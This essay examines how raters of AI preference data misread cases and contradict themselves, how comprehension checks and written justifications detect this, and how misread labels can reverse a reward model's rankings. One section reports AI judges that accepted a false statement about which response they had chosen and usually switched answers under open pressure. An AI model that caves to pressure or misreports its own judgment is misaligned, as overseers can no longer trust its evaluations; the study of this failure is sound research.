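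Their list does include a category called "errors", which covers 14 percent of the diverging MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of the HelpSteer2 ones. These are errors in the *responses*, such as invented facts and broken output, so the percentages don't measure how often raters' mistakes caused the disagreement. Raters may disagree about a flawed response because some missed the flaw, or because they all noticed it and some minded less, and the category doesn't separate the two.

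The list has no category for misreading. The researchers inferred the causes from the pairs without asking the raters, and they couldn't tell from a pair of responses what a rater had overlooked. Suppose two raters split on the nurse's question because one of them skipped the system message. A researcher would see that one response answers the question and the other declines, and would probably file the split under the list's "comply vs. refuse" category. The researcher could attribute the split to length even more easily, because almost any two responses differ in length.

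The people who sorted the disputed pairs by cause agreed only moderately with each other, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Their results are good evidence that many disputed pairs give raters something reasonable to disagree about, but weaker evidence that the raters actually disagreed for that reason.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and wrongly blame the raters. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants support their users' control over their own decisions, 468 crowdworkers scored 900 responses. The researchers measured agreement with alpha, a statistic that, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Individual crowdworkers reached 0.320 with the average of the others, while OpenAI's o3 reached 0.583 with the average crowdworker score. When the researchers inspected disagreements between people and AI raters,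 they tended to side with the AI and suggested that the crowdworkers might have lacked time or specialist knowledge. They may well be right, but their benchmark relies on AI raters, so they had an interest in trusting them.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

Comparing a rater's answers with their own earlier ones avoids some of this guesswork, because differences in taste between people can't explain any change in their answers. Ghafouri and colleagues make this comparison, and they are much less willing than Zhang and colleagues to assume that a label expresses a preference.

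They sorted the 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges by cause, and attributed 25 to the rater having no opinion and 14 to the rater forming one on the spot. Four looked like confusion about the task, including the 47 points for a repeated prompt, and they judged that only one reflected a real but unsettled opinion. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. A greeting leaves little to misread, so inconsistency that large must often have a cause other than misreading.

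The four cases of confusion, 9 percent of the 44, come closest to misreading. That percentage isn't an estimate of how often raters misread, because the researchers had selected exchanges on which raters contradicted themselves. The researchers also inferred the causes without asking the raters, as in *Diverging Preferences*.

Ghafouri and colleagues analyzed PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. The less consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts.

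The researchers think inconsistent raters pull the verdicts towards leniency rather than just adding noise that cancels out, so a system trained on those verdicts could learn to be too permissive. They argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistencies, which persist among raters who passed attention checks and judged clear cases consistently.

The 18.6 percent isn't an error rate either, because removing raters changes whose opinions count, and nothing independent of the ratings shows that the new majority is closer to the truth. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether this kind of filtering produces a better reward model. Part of the link between consistency and severity could also come from the scale. Someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has much less room for gaps of 15 points than someone who uses the whole scale. Filtering for consistency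 might therefore remove some people with moderate but sincere views.

Both accounts can be true of the same data, since two people can have lasting differences in taste while each also gives unstable scores. They conflict over what a developer should assume when raters split and nobody knows why. Zhang and colleagues would generally preserve the disagreement, while Ghafouri and colleagues would first check whether the scores reflect real opinions.

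Misreadings can mislead developers whether they preserve raters' labels or screen them for consistency. If a rater always skips system messages, their labels pass a consistency check, and preserving those labels treats a reading habit as a point of view. A rater with firm opinions fails the check if they miss a line on Monday and see it on Friday.

Annotators are also inconsistent on other datasets. Xu and Jurgens cite a study by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time across four language tasks. How a task is set up also matters. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 people in a graduate computer science course relabel 720 comparisons from HH. Each person judged the same material both by scoring responses one at a time and by choosing between them. The researchers separated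 the two tasks in time and reshuffled the order.

When two people chose between the same responses, they gave the same answer 59 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.40. A person's choices matched the preferences implied by their own scores 60 percent of the time. So people agreed with themselves across the two tasks about as often as they agreed with someone else on the choice task. Many of the mismatches involved ties. If "no preference" counts as compatible with either response, agreement rises to 81 percent between two people and 88 percent between one person's choices and scores.

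The sets of cases that caused serious disagreement in the two tasks overlapped by only about 25 percent. Both tasks used the same text, so a line that some people missed and others noticed should often have divided them in both. This suggests most of the disputes had other causes. One possible cause is that the instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined. But a line that nearly everyone missed would have produced agreement, so Dsouza and Kovatchev could not have found it by looking for disputes.

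### Having raters review their own reasons

A more direct method is to have raters write down a reason for each label and later judge the label again. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this in *VARIERR NLI* with four annotators and 500 pairs of sentences. The annotators, all trained in computational linguistics, decided whether the first sentence of each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each, which produced 1,933 explanations.

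At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations, including their own, without names. They judged whether each one made sense for its label, making 7,732 judgments in total. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation. If at least one did, they counted the label as legitimate variation, even if everyone else had chosen differently.

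In one pair, the first sentence says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator decided that the first implied the second and explained, "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper." In the second round, all four annotators, including that one, rejected this answer. Judging by the explanation, the annotator had misread cents as dollars.

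Annotators also withdrew labels for other reasons. On the same pair, another annotator chose "contradiction" because the text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5, but later rejected that explanation, while two colleagues accepted it. The annotator had read the price correctly but changed their mind about what followed from it, since a low minimum price doesn't rule out a high maximum. For a pair about Jesuits in Asia, an annotator wrote the explanation "the speaker does not understand", which has nothing to do with either sentence. It looks like a slip, perhaps meant for a different item.

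Overall, annotators stood by 88.6 percent of their explanations. In 37.6 percent of the 500 items, at least one label counted as an error. That share is much higher than the 11.4 percent of explanations that annotators did not stand by, because each item had nearly four explanations on average, so there were several chances for one to fail.

Agreement on the labels, again measured by a version of alpha, was 0.35 at first. It rose to 0.50 after Weber-Genzel and colleagues removed the labels that annotators had rejected themselves, so mistakes explained part of the original disagreement, but much of it remained. Removing labels whose explanations the other annotators had rejected raised agreement to 0.69, but removing labels that others object to is bound to increase agreement.

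The method can also test whether an unpopular label is likely to be wrong. The researchers ranked all 878 distinct labels by how few of 100 crowdworkers had chosen them in an earlier project. Among the 100 least popular, 35 were errors by the annotators' own account, compared with about 15 in a random 100. Unpopular labels were therefore more likely to be errors, but most of the 100 were still defended by at least one annotator after rereading. Ranking the labels by how few colleagues accepted their explanations worked better, with 47 errors in the first 100, and using GPT-4 to judge the explanations instead found 46.

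A reanalysis by Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, found that whether ambiguous items had more errors depended on how an error was defined. When they counted any departure from the consensus as an error, the odds of one were about nine times higher on ambiguous items. That result is somewhat circular, because they had identified the ambiguous items partly from the annotations. The odds were about a third lower on ambiguous items when they counted only labels that annotators had rejected themselves. This second result is more informative because it shows that people who disagreed over an ambiguous sentence usually stood by their reasons. A developer who used the majority as the standard would therefore have recorded many defensible readings as mistakes.

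How often annotators rejected their own labels depended far more on the annotator than on the sentences. With only four annotators, it is hard to tell whether some made more mistakes or were stricter with themselves. Chew and colleagues also warn that annotators who consistently agree with each other may share a shortcut rather than a point of view, such as deciding that one sentence implies another because it uses the same words. In preference data, a group of raters who all skip system messages could likewise appear to share an opinion.

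In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had annotators label what Reddit comments implied, such as who was being criticised and for what. The annotators then reviewed 47 of the English comments with access to each other's answers and sorted their disagreements by cause. They attributed disagreements to error in 2 to 21 percent of comments, depending on the question. In most of the other disagreements, the answers were all correct at once or rested on different but valid interpretations.

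The proportion of errors varied a great deal between questions, however. On whether the implied claim was positive, neutral or negative, the annotators initially agreed on 55 percent of the comments. They later attributed their disagreements on another 21 percent to error, which is nearly half of all the disagreements on that question. They reviewed only comments where they had already agreed on the basic questions, such as whether the comment was potentially toxic, so the sample leaves out cases where one of them had misunderstood the comment more completely.

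None of these percentages can be applied to preference data. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested their method only on sentence pairs, which they took from an existing collection of pairs chosen because people disagreed about them. The texts were also much shorter than a chatbot conversation, and each annotator spent about 41 hours over two rounds, or roughly five minutes per item. By contrast, Google's contract raters have complained of ten-minute limits for entire tasks.

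Annotators who review their own judgments after seeing colleagues' explanations may also give up a sound one because they are outnumbered, even when the explanations are anonymous. And a second reading corrects a misreading only if the rater notices what they missed the first time. If the line about nurses is still in a grey box that raters overlook, a rater who wrote "the user may be suicidal, so B is safer" will probably endorse that reason a month later, and so will colleagues who missed the same line. A more careful reader could still spot the mistake from the written reason.

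## Comprehension checks and what they can show

A comprehension check is a question that a rater who misunderstood the case or the instructions should get wrong. It gives more direct evidence of understanding than agreement rates or second readings do. Developers and researchers use four main kinds, and a pass means something different for each.

| Check | Example | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
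|---|---|---|---|
| Entry test | Before starting work, a candidate reads a passage and answers questions about it | The candidate could read that well on the day | Whether they read the hospital's system message six weeks later |
| Attention check | A line in the form asks the rater to choose "strongly disagree" | The rater read that line | Whether they read anything else |
| Question about the facts of the case | "According to the system message, who uses this service?" | The rater knew that fact or could find it | Whether they knew it when they chose a response |
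| Request to restate the case | "Describe in one sentence who is asking and what they want" | The rater has an accurate picture of whatever the sentence covers | Facts that the sentence leaves out |

A question about the facts measures different things depending on when raters see it. If they see it before choosing a response, it prompts them to check the system message and may prevent a misreading, so the pass rate no longer shows how often they would have misread the case unprompted. If they see it afterwards with the case still on screen, a rater who skipped the system message can look up the answer and leave the label unchanged. Hiding the case first prevents this, but raters who read the line about nurses and forgot it will also fail.

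Asking raters to restate the case gives them no options to guess from, and it can reveal misreadings that nobody thought to ask about. The summaries that contractors write on Project Lily are a check of this kind. But somebody has to read the answers, and a summary can be accurate but uninformative. In the hospital case, a rater could correctly write "The user asks which medicines are dangerous together" without knowing that the user is a nurse.

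### What laboratories test

Meta has described its entry tests in unusual detail. People who applied to label data for Llama 2, a family of chat models released in 2023, took four tests. The first took 50 minutes and had three parts, covering grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. Candidates had to score 90 percent on the first part to continue to the other two. If Meta lists the parts in order, the 90 percent requirement applied to grammar.

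The next test had 42 questions covering sensitive topics, answer ranking and answer writing, and candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80 percent of the answers. Another test asked them to grade and rank responses in 31 questions that Meta's team had already answered. To pass, they had to match the team's preferences on at least 27, or 87 percent. In the last test, candidates wrote answers to prompts.

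Only the reading section tested comprehension directly. The other sections mainly tested whether candidates shared Meta's standards, which is useful to know before hiring someone to apply them. But a candidate can match the team's ranking without understanding the prompt, just as raters can agree with each other without understanding it.

OpenAI's published criteria for screening InstructGPT contractors did not include a reading test. The company measured how often candidates agreed with its researchers on rankings and on which texts were sensitive, with a cutoff of about 75 percent agreement. It also scored answers they wrote to sensitive prompts, with a cutoff of about 6 out of 7, and asked which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. In a later survey, all 19 contractors who replied agreed that the instructions had made their task clear. This is some evidence that the instructions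 were clear but little evidence that the contractors understood each prompt, since a person who has misread a prompt usually thinks it was clear.

InstructGPT's contractors answered some questions about individual prompts, such as whether a prompt contained explicit constraints. About a quarter of the prompts in the reward model's training data did. A contractor who missed a constraint would get this question wrong, so OpenAI could have checked contractors' understanding by comparing their answers with a second person's. It published the answers to describe how varied its data were.

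An earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), came closer to checking how raters read each item. Labelers compared summaries of Reddit posts, and before they saw a post, they wrote down their "naive interpretations" of its summaries. The researchers found that this exposed ambiguities that a labeler who already knew the story might have missed. It also recorded how the labeler understood each summary, but it couldn't show whether they then read the post carefully.

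The project chose its labelers for speed and agreement with the researchers. On one set of comparisons, the researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time, and labelers agreed with them 77 percent of the time, so a strict agreement threshold would have failed the researchers themselves. The researchers' agreement was about 95 percent on comparisons they had discussed with each other. Discussion could have corrected misreadings, but it could also have persuaded people to give up sincere preferences.

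These accounts date from 2020 to 2023. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) surveyed public documents on six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. He found limited information on how developers select and train annotators, and less disclosure about human feedback in recent work. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell how often, if at all, developers now check that raters understand the cases they judge.

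### Failure rates in other research

Psychologists and philosophers often give people a short invented scenario and then check whether they understood it. In *Forget the Folk*, Clark, Winegard and Baumeister (2019) ran seven studies on whether people think free will is compatible with determinism, the idea that earlier events make everything that happens inevitable. In one study, 356 students read a description of determinism and later answered two comprehension questions about it. When asked whether people's desires, beliefs and decisions affect what they do, 67.9 percent answered correctly, and 67.1 percent did so when asked whether anyone could act differently from how they do. The description had answered both questions almost word for word, stating, for example, that people's mental states "do have an effect on what they do".

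Students did better when the right answer matched what most people already believe. In another of the studies, they read either that human decisions were inevitable or that they were not, and then answered whether particular events would make a decision certain. Of those who read that decisions were not inevitable, 80.8 percent passed, compared with 40.7 percent of those who read the opposite. Most people think they could have chosen otherwise, so a student who ignored the text would tend to pass in the first group and fail in the second. In preference data, a question about who the user is would show little about whether raters had understood the scenario if the correct answer was "a member of the public", because raters would assume that about any user.

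Other researchers later reported much higher failure rates. In one study, fewer than 3 percent of participants understood determinism without making any of three common errors. Cova and Martinez (2024), in *Failure to Comprehend Determinism or Failure to Measure Comprehension?*, replied that the samples were unreliable and some of the questions were faulty. They had 180 people read one description of a deterministic universe and tested their comprehension in three ways. The pass rate was 72 percent when participants were asked whether a woman there could have picked a different dessert, 82 percent when they were asked whether she would pick the same one every time a time traveller watched the day replay, and 93 percent on a set of general statements about that universe.

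The same readers therefore had a failure rate of 28, 18 or 7 percent, depending on the questions. Cova and Martinez suspect that some people took "could have" to mean "could have if she had wanted to", which is true even in a deterministic universe. Those people would have misread the check but understood the scenario. This criticism might also apply to Clark and colleagues' questions, although the reply was not aimed at them.

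The complaint about samples concerned Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, so it doesn't apply to the students. Cova and Martinez gave the same survey to workers there and on Prolific, a similar service for research studies. Nearly everyone passed an easy true-or-false question, including 287 of the 299 Mechanical Turk workers. Harder questions asked whether a person could have acted differently, and about three quarters of the Prolific group passed them, compared with less than a quarter of the Mechanical Turk group. Of the Mechanical Turk workers who read about a bank robber, 55 percent agreed that he deserved praise for the robbery and 88 percent agreed that he deserved blame.

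About 80 percent of the Mechanical Turk workers correctly agreed that the character lived in Universe A, but only about 40 percent rejected the statement that he lived in Universe B. Cova and Martinez concluded that many of these workers were clicking at random towards the "agree" end of the scale, which is enough to pass some attention checks. Including checks with correct answers at both ends of the scale would catch people who agree with everything.

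Most workers also failed a test of reading long texts. For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) needed people to answer questions about articles of several thousand words. Their qualification test used a passage of about 3,000 words and ten multiple-choice questions, two of them deliberately ambiguous. To pass, workers had to answer at least seven of the eight clear questions correctly, spot at least one of the ambiguous ones, and recognise at least half of the clear ones as clear. Of the 148 people who took the test, 45 (30.4 percent) passed. All 148 had more than 1,000 accepted tasks and an acceptance rate of at least 98 percent, so an excellent work record is weak evidence that someone can read a long text carefully.

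Pang and colleagues also tested how well people could answer questions without reading the full article. Workers saw a question with four options, then had about 40 seconds to skim or search the text. They answered 48.2 percent correctly, well above the 25 percent expected from guessing, and improved from 39.5 percent in the first round to 58.4 percent in the last. The researchers think the workers had learned better ways to search. A rater could likewise pass a check on the hospital case by searching the page for "nurse". A question that requires facts from several places is harder to answer this way.

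None of these failure rates is an estimate of the misreading rate in preference data, because the texts are very different and the people differ too. Half of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model had 64 tokens (roughly 50 English words) or fewer, although many conversations with current chatbots are far longer. Many readers resist an abstract idea like determinism, but they can easily grasp that a user is a nurse once they have seen it. Contractors have usually passed an entry test and can lose their jobs over poor work, but they may also judge hundreds of cases under time pressure.

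A rater can fail a qualification test without misreading a case. Pang and colleagues' test also required raters to judge the quality of questions, so its 70 percent failure rate does not measure how often they misread. A check on one fact also misses misreadings of every other fact in the case.

### Correcting for guesses

Some people who pass a check were just lucky. Let f be the share of people who understood, and g the chance that someone who did not understand picks the right answer anyway. If everyone who understood passes, the overall pass rate is

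P = f + (1 − f)g

which gives

f = (P − g) / (1 − g)

In the study where 67.9 percent of students passed, a 50 percent chance of a lucky guess would mean that

f = (0.679 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.36

so only about 36 percent understood. But the students could choose between "yes", "no" and "I don't know". Setting g at 0.5 assumes that confused readers chose "yes" or "no" at random and never admitted that they didn't know. If they picked among all three options at random, g would be one third and 52 percent would have understood. If they all chose "I don't know", there would be no lucky guesses and the figure would be the full 67.9 percent.

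Some confused readers probably guess. In a follow-up by Clark and colleagues, participants judged whether free will and determinism were compatible. They could answer "I don't know", but a third of those who gave a definite answer reported that not understanding the arguments had influenced their answer at least somewhat.

The larger problem is that the formula assumes confused people guess at random, whereas a misreading usually pushes them towards a particular answer. A student who ignored the text would probably answer "yes", which was correct, because it is common sense that desires affect behaviour. If that raised g to 0.6, the estimated share who understood would fall to 20 percent. But a student who wrongly took determinism to mean that desires have no effect would consistently answer "no" and never pass by luck, so the formula would subtract a lucky guess that nobody had made.

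The pass rate on a well-chosen question about the hospital case would need little correction. Nearly all raters who skipped the system message would answer that the service was for the general public, and they would fail. The pass rate would then be a fair estimate of how many raters knew the fact, because g, the share of raters unaware of the fact who still pass, would be close to zero. If the service really were for the general public, nearly all the raters who skipped the message would pass. With g close to one, no formula could recover how many raters understood.

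Asking more questions also makes it harder to pass by luck. A person who guesses at random passes one yes-or-no question half the time, but gets four right only once in 16 attempts. In *Social setting, intuition, and experience in lab experiments interact to shape cooperative decision-making*, Capraro and Cococcioni (2018) asked participants four questions about the rules of a money-sharing game. Only 449 of 949 answered all four correctly, and the researchers estimated that 5 percent of the total had passed by chance.

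### Why a convincing justification is weak evidence

Developers could instead ask raters to justify each label. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how closely such justifications depend on the choices they are supposed to explain. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of responses from the HH dataset and wrote reasons for about half of their choices. For four of the 20 pairs, the page asking for reasons showed the response they had rejected, under the false heading "You selected this response as the better one."

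In 91 percent of the 200 swaps, the participant wrote a justification without pointing out the swap. Of the 50 participants, 39 never pointed out a swap. One participant, asked why Lucifer is called the morning star, had chosen a response about the planet Venus. The page then showed the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. The participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

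The 91 percent probably overstates how many swaps went unnoticed. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the written reasons mentioned it explicitly, and some people may have seen the change and assumed that they had misclicked or that the website was faulty. 40 percent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Nine described them in a questionnaire afterwards but had not objected to any at the time. Some written reasons fitted the response the person had originally chosen better than the one on the screen, which suggests that the person remembered the original choice.

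The experiment shows that people can write plausible reasons for a choice they never made, using whatever text is in front of them. A rater who preferred the crisis line because they had skipped the system message could still write that it was "clear, caring and responsible", and a reviewer couldn't tell from that what the rater had read. The experiment doesn't measure misreading either, since a participant may have understood both responses when choosing and then defended the wrong one out of politeness or haste.

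Justifications are better at revealing misreadings than at ruling them out. If a rater writes that "the user may be suicidal", a reviewer can compare this with the system message and find the mistake. The annotator who explained a label with "5 dollars" when the text said 5 cents revealed a misreading in the same way. But a justification that mentions no facts from the scenario can't be checked like this.

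Wu also tried the switch on 15 AI judges. After a judge had chosen a response and explained why, the next message treated the other response as its choice and asked what made it stronger. Nine judges nearly always objected, going along with the false statement in at most 1.5 percent of cases. The other six went along with it in 4.1 to 33.0 percent of cases.

Some of the judges that objected were relying on their earlier explanations, which were still in the conversation. When Wu had the judges first answer with only a letter, four of the 15 accepted the false statement significantly more often. For DeepSeek-R1, the acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. Six judges almost always objected, whether or not they had an explanation to refer to.

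Open pressure had a much stronger effect. In a separate condition, when the follow-up message argued that the other response was much better and suggested that the judge reconsider, the median judge switched to that response 91.4 percent of the time. Switching doesn't prove that the judge had misread the case at first, but it makes follow-up questions risky as a check, because a question that hints at an answer may produce that answer. The judges included Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of them among the strongest models of late 2026, which may behave differently.

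### Excluding people who fail

Discarding the work of raters who fail a check can distort the data in new ways. Suppose raters judge 800 short cases and 200 long ones, and fail a check on 5 percent of the short cases and 40 percent of the long ones. Discarding those judgments leaves 760 short cases and 120 long ones, so the share of long cases drops from 20 percent to less than 14 percent. The reward model would then learn least about the cases that people find hardest to read. Pang and colleagues avoided this kind of loss by collecting replacements from a new reader whenever a worker disagreed with the question writer on at least 40 percent of an article's questions.

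Excluding people who fail comprehension checks can also remove some groups more than others. Capraro and Cococcioni told some participants to decide within ten seconds and others to wait at least thirty. Of the 449 who passed the comprehension questions, 246 had been told to wait and 203 to hurry. If the two groups started out equal in size, the hurried group failed more often, though a gap this large could occasionally arise by chance. A developer who excluded raters for failing might likewise remove more of those with the tightest deadlines.

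Some people fail comprehension checks because they disagree with what they read. Clark and colleagues suggest that students may have failed partly because they rejected determinism. In the hospital case, a rater could read the system message, doubt that everyone using the service is a nurse, and answer the question "Who is the user?" with "possibly a patient". Excluding that rater would remove an opinion about how far to trust system messages. Asking who the users are according to the system message would distinguish raters who doubt the message from those who misread it.

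Excluding people sometimes makes little difference to the results. Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, gave people scenarios about wasted time or money and later asked which one the scenario had involved. Of the 1,348 people who started, 821 met all the requirements, which also included criteria such as English proficiency, taking the survey seriously and finishing it. The conclusions were the same with and without the excluded participants. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, leaving out labelers who often disagreed with the researchers did not improve the reward model. These results don't show that misreading is harmless, because neither project looked separately at people who had misread something.

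### When an AI tool takes the check

All these checks assume that whoever answers the question also chose the label. But a rater can have a chatbot answer the question about the system message and then pick a response without reading anything, in which case passing the check shows only that the chatbot understood the message. If the chatbot also picks the response, passing reflects the chatbot's understanding, not the rater's.

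Correct answers to difficult reading questions used to be some evidence that a human had read the text. In 2021 the best model that Pang and colleagues tested answered 55.4 percent of their questions correctly, compared with 93.5 percent for people. Models have improved so much since then that a correct answer is no longer good evidence of a human reader. Restatements aren't good evidence either, since a chatbot can write a fluent and accurate summary in seconds.

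Researchers have added technical barriers. Wu used a bot-detection tool, looked for unusual response patterns and disabled copying and pasting. Cova and Martinez asked participants whether they were robots, and which day comes third if Monday is the first day of the week. Such measures can stop simple automated programs, but a current chatbot can name the day, and a worker can photograph the screen and retype the chatbot's answer. Cox reported that OpenAI contractors have lost their jobs for using AI, but no one seems to have published a count of how often raters use it to pass comprehension checks.

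## How misread labels change a reward model

Misread labels that get past a developer's checks enter the training data. They tend to favour one response, whereas accidental slips mostly favour each response about equally often. The Bradley-Terry formula shows how much this difference matters.

For a pair of responses, A and B, let d be the margin between them that careful raters' labels would produce. A share σ(d) of careful raters pick A. If d is 1.5 in the hospital case, about 82 percent of the raters who know that the user is a nurse pick the response that names the medicines.

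### Random flips

Now suppose that chance reverses each label with probability e, whatever the case says. A label favours A if a careful rater picked A and the label survived, or if the rater picked B and chance reversed it:

P = (1 − e)σ(d) + eσ(−d)

Since σ(−d) equals 1 − σ(d), this is the same as

P − ½ = (1 − 2e)(σ(d) − ½)

Flips therefore multiply A's lead over an even split by 1 − 2e. Flipping 10 percent of the labels leaves four fifths of the lead, and flipping 30 percent leaves two fifths. A stays ahead until half the labels are flipped. A reward model that fits the labels exactly learns the margin ln(P/(1 − P)), which is smaller than 1.5 but still positive. The factor is the same for every pair, so random flips don't favour any kind of response.

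### Misreading

Let d′ be the margin in the case that misreading raters imagine, and m the misreading rate for cases of this kind. Then

P = (1 − m)σ(d) + mσ(d′)

Raters who mistake the nurse for a person at risk will probably strongly prefer the crisis line. Suppose d′ is −3, so 95 percent of them pick B. If 30 percent of raters misread the case, the share of labels for A is 0.7 × 0.818 + 0.3 × 0.047, or about 0.587, and the learned margin is 0.35. If 30 percent of labels were flipped at random instead, the margin would be 0.52.

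| Share of judgments affected | Learned margin with random flips | Learned margin with misreading |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 10% | 1.12 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 30% | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| 40% | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 45% | 0.13 | −0.12 |
| 50% | 0.00 | −0.27 |

The two columns stay close at low rates, so in this example a developer would have little reason to care which kind of error the data contain if only one rater in ten is affected. They part company near the point where the preference reverses. Setting P to ½ and solving for m gives

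m = (σ(d) − ½) / (σ(d) − σ(d′)) = 0.318 / 0.770 ≈ 0.41

When more than 41 percent of raters misread the case, the reward model scores B, the crisis line, higher than A, even if most raters read the case correctly and most of those preferred A. This happens because the raters who misread the case prefer B more consistently than the others prefer A.

Misreading isn't always worse than random label flips. Random flips have the same effect as a misreading with d′ = −d, where the imagined case favours B as strongly as the real one favours A. The order of A and B can therefore reverse with fewer than half the raters misreading only if the imagined case favours B more strongly than the real one favours A. If it favours B more weakly, more than half must misread before the order reverses. If it also favours A, as when raters mistake the nurses for pharmacists, the order never reverses.

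Misreading reverses the order of close pairs much more easily. If careful raters favour A by only 57 to 43 percent, a margin of about 0.3, and d′ is still −3, a misreading rate of 14 percent is enough to reverse the order.

The effect on a reward model depends on the misreading rate within each kind of case, which can be far higher than the rate for the whole dataset. Suppose that a tenth of the cases contain a line like the one about nurses, and that raters misread 45 percent of the time in those cases and never elsewhere. The overall misreading rate is only 4.5 percent. If 4.5 percent of all labels were flipped at random instead, every margin of 1.5 would shrink to about 1.32 and no preference would reverse. The concentrated misreading reverses the preference in the affected tenth of the cases and leaves the rest of the dataset unchanged.

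Collecting more labels helps with random errors but not with misreadings. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), researchers trained reward models on 300,000 comparisons with labels drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, so that 33.6 percent differed from the noiseless labels. The scaling trend their theory predicted still appeared, though slightly less cleanly, and they suspect that noisy labels need more comparisons before the errors average out. Misreadings don't average out, so with m at 0.45, more labels only bring the share for A closer to 47 percent.

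### Cases with more than two responses

The formula treats each pair separately, but a reward model gives each response one score and uses it in every comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when hidden context, such as a rater's false belief, influences the labels, the model ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the average probability that raters prefer it to each of the other responses.

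The proof assumes unlimited labels, with every pair compared equally often, and a model that can give any response any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that a real reward model is trained on only a small sample of comparisons and has to generalise from one prompt to another.

Under these assumptions, misreading can reverse a preference sooner than the two-response formula suggests. Add a third response to the hospital case, C, which is nonsense. Careful raters would score A at 1.5, B at 0 and C at −4. Raters who believe that the user is at risk would give B and C the same scores but put A at −3, because a list of dangerous medicines looks to them barely better than nonsense. If 40 percent of raters misread the case, the results are as follows:

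| Comparison | Share of labels for the first response |
|---|---|
| A against B | 51.0% |
| A against C | 89.0% |
| B against C | 98.2% |

A narrowly wins its direct comparison with B. But A's average is 70.0 percent and B's is 73.6 percent, so the reward model scores B higher. With C in the data, the order of A and B reverses at a misreading rate of 36 percent instead of 41 percent.

Random flips don't change the order of the averages as long as they reverse fewer than half the labels, because they pull every percentage towards 50 by the same factor. Similarly, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the scores keep the right order if the hidden influence adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response, under a mild condition on the distribution's shape. In the example, the noise doesn't have the same distribution for every response, because misreading lowers the value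 of A by 4.5 and leaves B and C unchanged.

### Experiments with random errors

Most experiments on wrong labels flip labels at random, which is easy to do with an existing dataset. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) randomly swapped the chosen and rejected responses in four public datasets, including HH and UltraFeedback, and trained reward models with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters on the altered data. With 30 percent of the labels flipped, 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept at least 90 percent of their peak accuracy. They conclude that flips do not affect performance until they reach 30 to 40 percent of the labels.

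That overstates the weakest result, in which a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH kept only 79 percent of its peak accuracy. A model that started at 70 percent accuracy would fall to about 55 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The general pattern still matches the flip formula's prediction. As the flip rate rose, the probabilities that the models assigned to the better response moved towards 0.5 but mostly stayed above it.

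Accuracy in these tests is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen response higher. It depends only on the sign of the margin between the two scores, so a model that has learned a margin of 0.52 where it should have learned 1.5 is just as accurate.

Wu also measured the margin in a separate experiment from the one with switched responses. He trained two reward models on HH, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, after randomly swapping between 0 and 50 percent of the training labels. The average margin halved when 16.3 percent of the labels were swapped for the smaller model and 32.6 percent for the larger one. The flip formula gives 22 percent for a pair with a margin of 1.5 and never more than 25 percent for any pair, so its assumption that a reward model fits each pair exactly evidently did not hold for the larger model.

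Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10 percent of the labels were swapped, and by 4.5 points when 30 percent were. But the model trained with 10 percent swaps preferred a different response from the model trained without swaps in 11 percent of the test pairs, and the model trained with 30 percent swaps did so in 20 percent. Some of these changes moved towards the test label and others away from it, so they mostly cancelled out in the accuracy figure.

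The corrupted models also relied more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.16 in the clean model and 0.29 with 30 percent of the labels swapped. When Wu swapped half of the labels, which removes all information about quality, the model's ranking of responses still had a correlation of 0.39 with their length. Random labeling errors can therefore give a reward model a systematic bias toward longer responses.

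Wu then tested whether the weaker signal mattered when a reward model chose among responses. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 candidate responses. A reward model picked the one it scored highest (best-of-N selection), and a model trained on the original labels graded the choice. A clean reward model's choices were graded 0.335 higher than random ones. The gain shrank as corruption increased and disappeared at 50 percent.

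In every condition, the score of the selected response rose as the model had more candidates to choose from, even when the choice was no better than random, so the corrupted models' own scores did not show that they were choosing badly. The grader was trained on HH's original labels, so it could share any misreadings in them.

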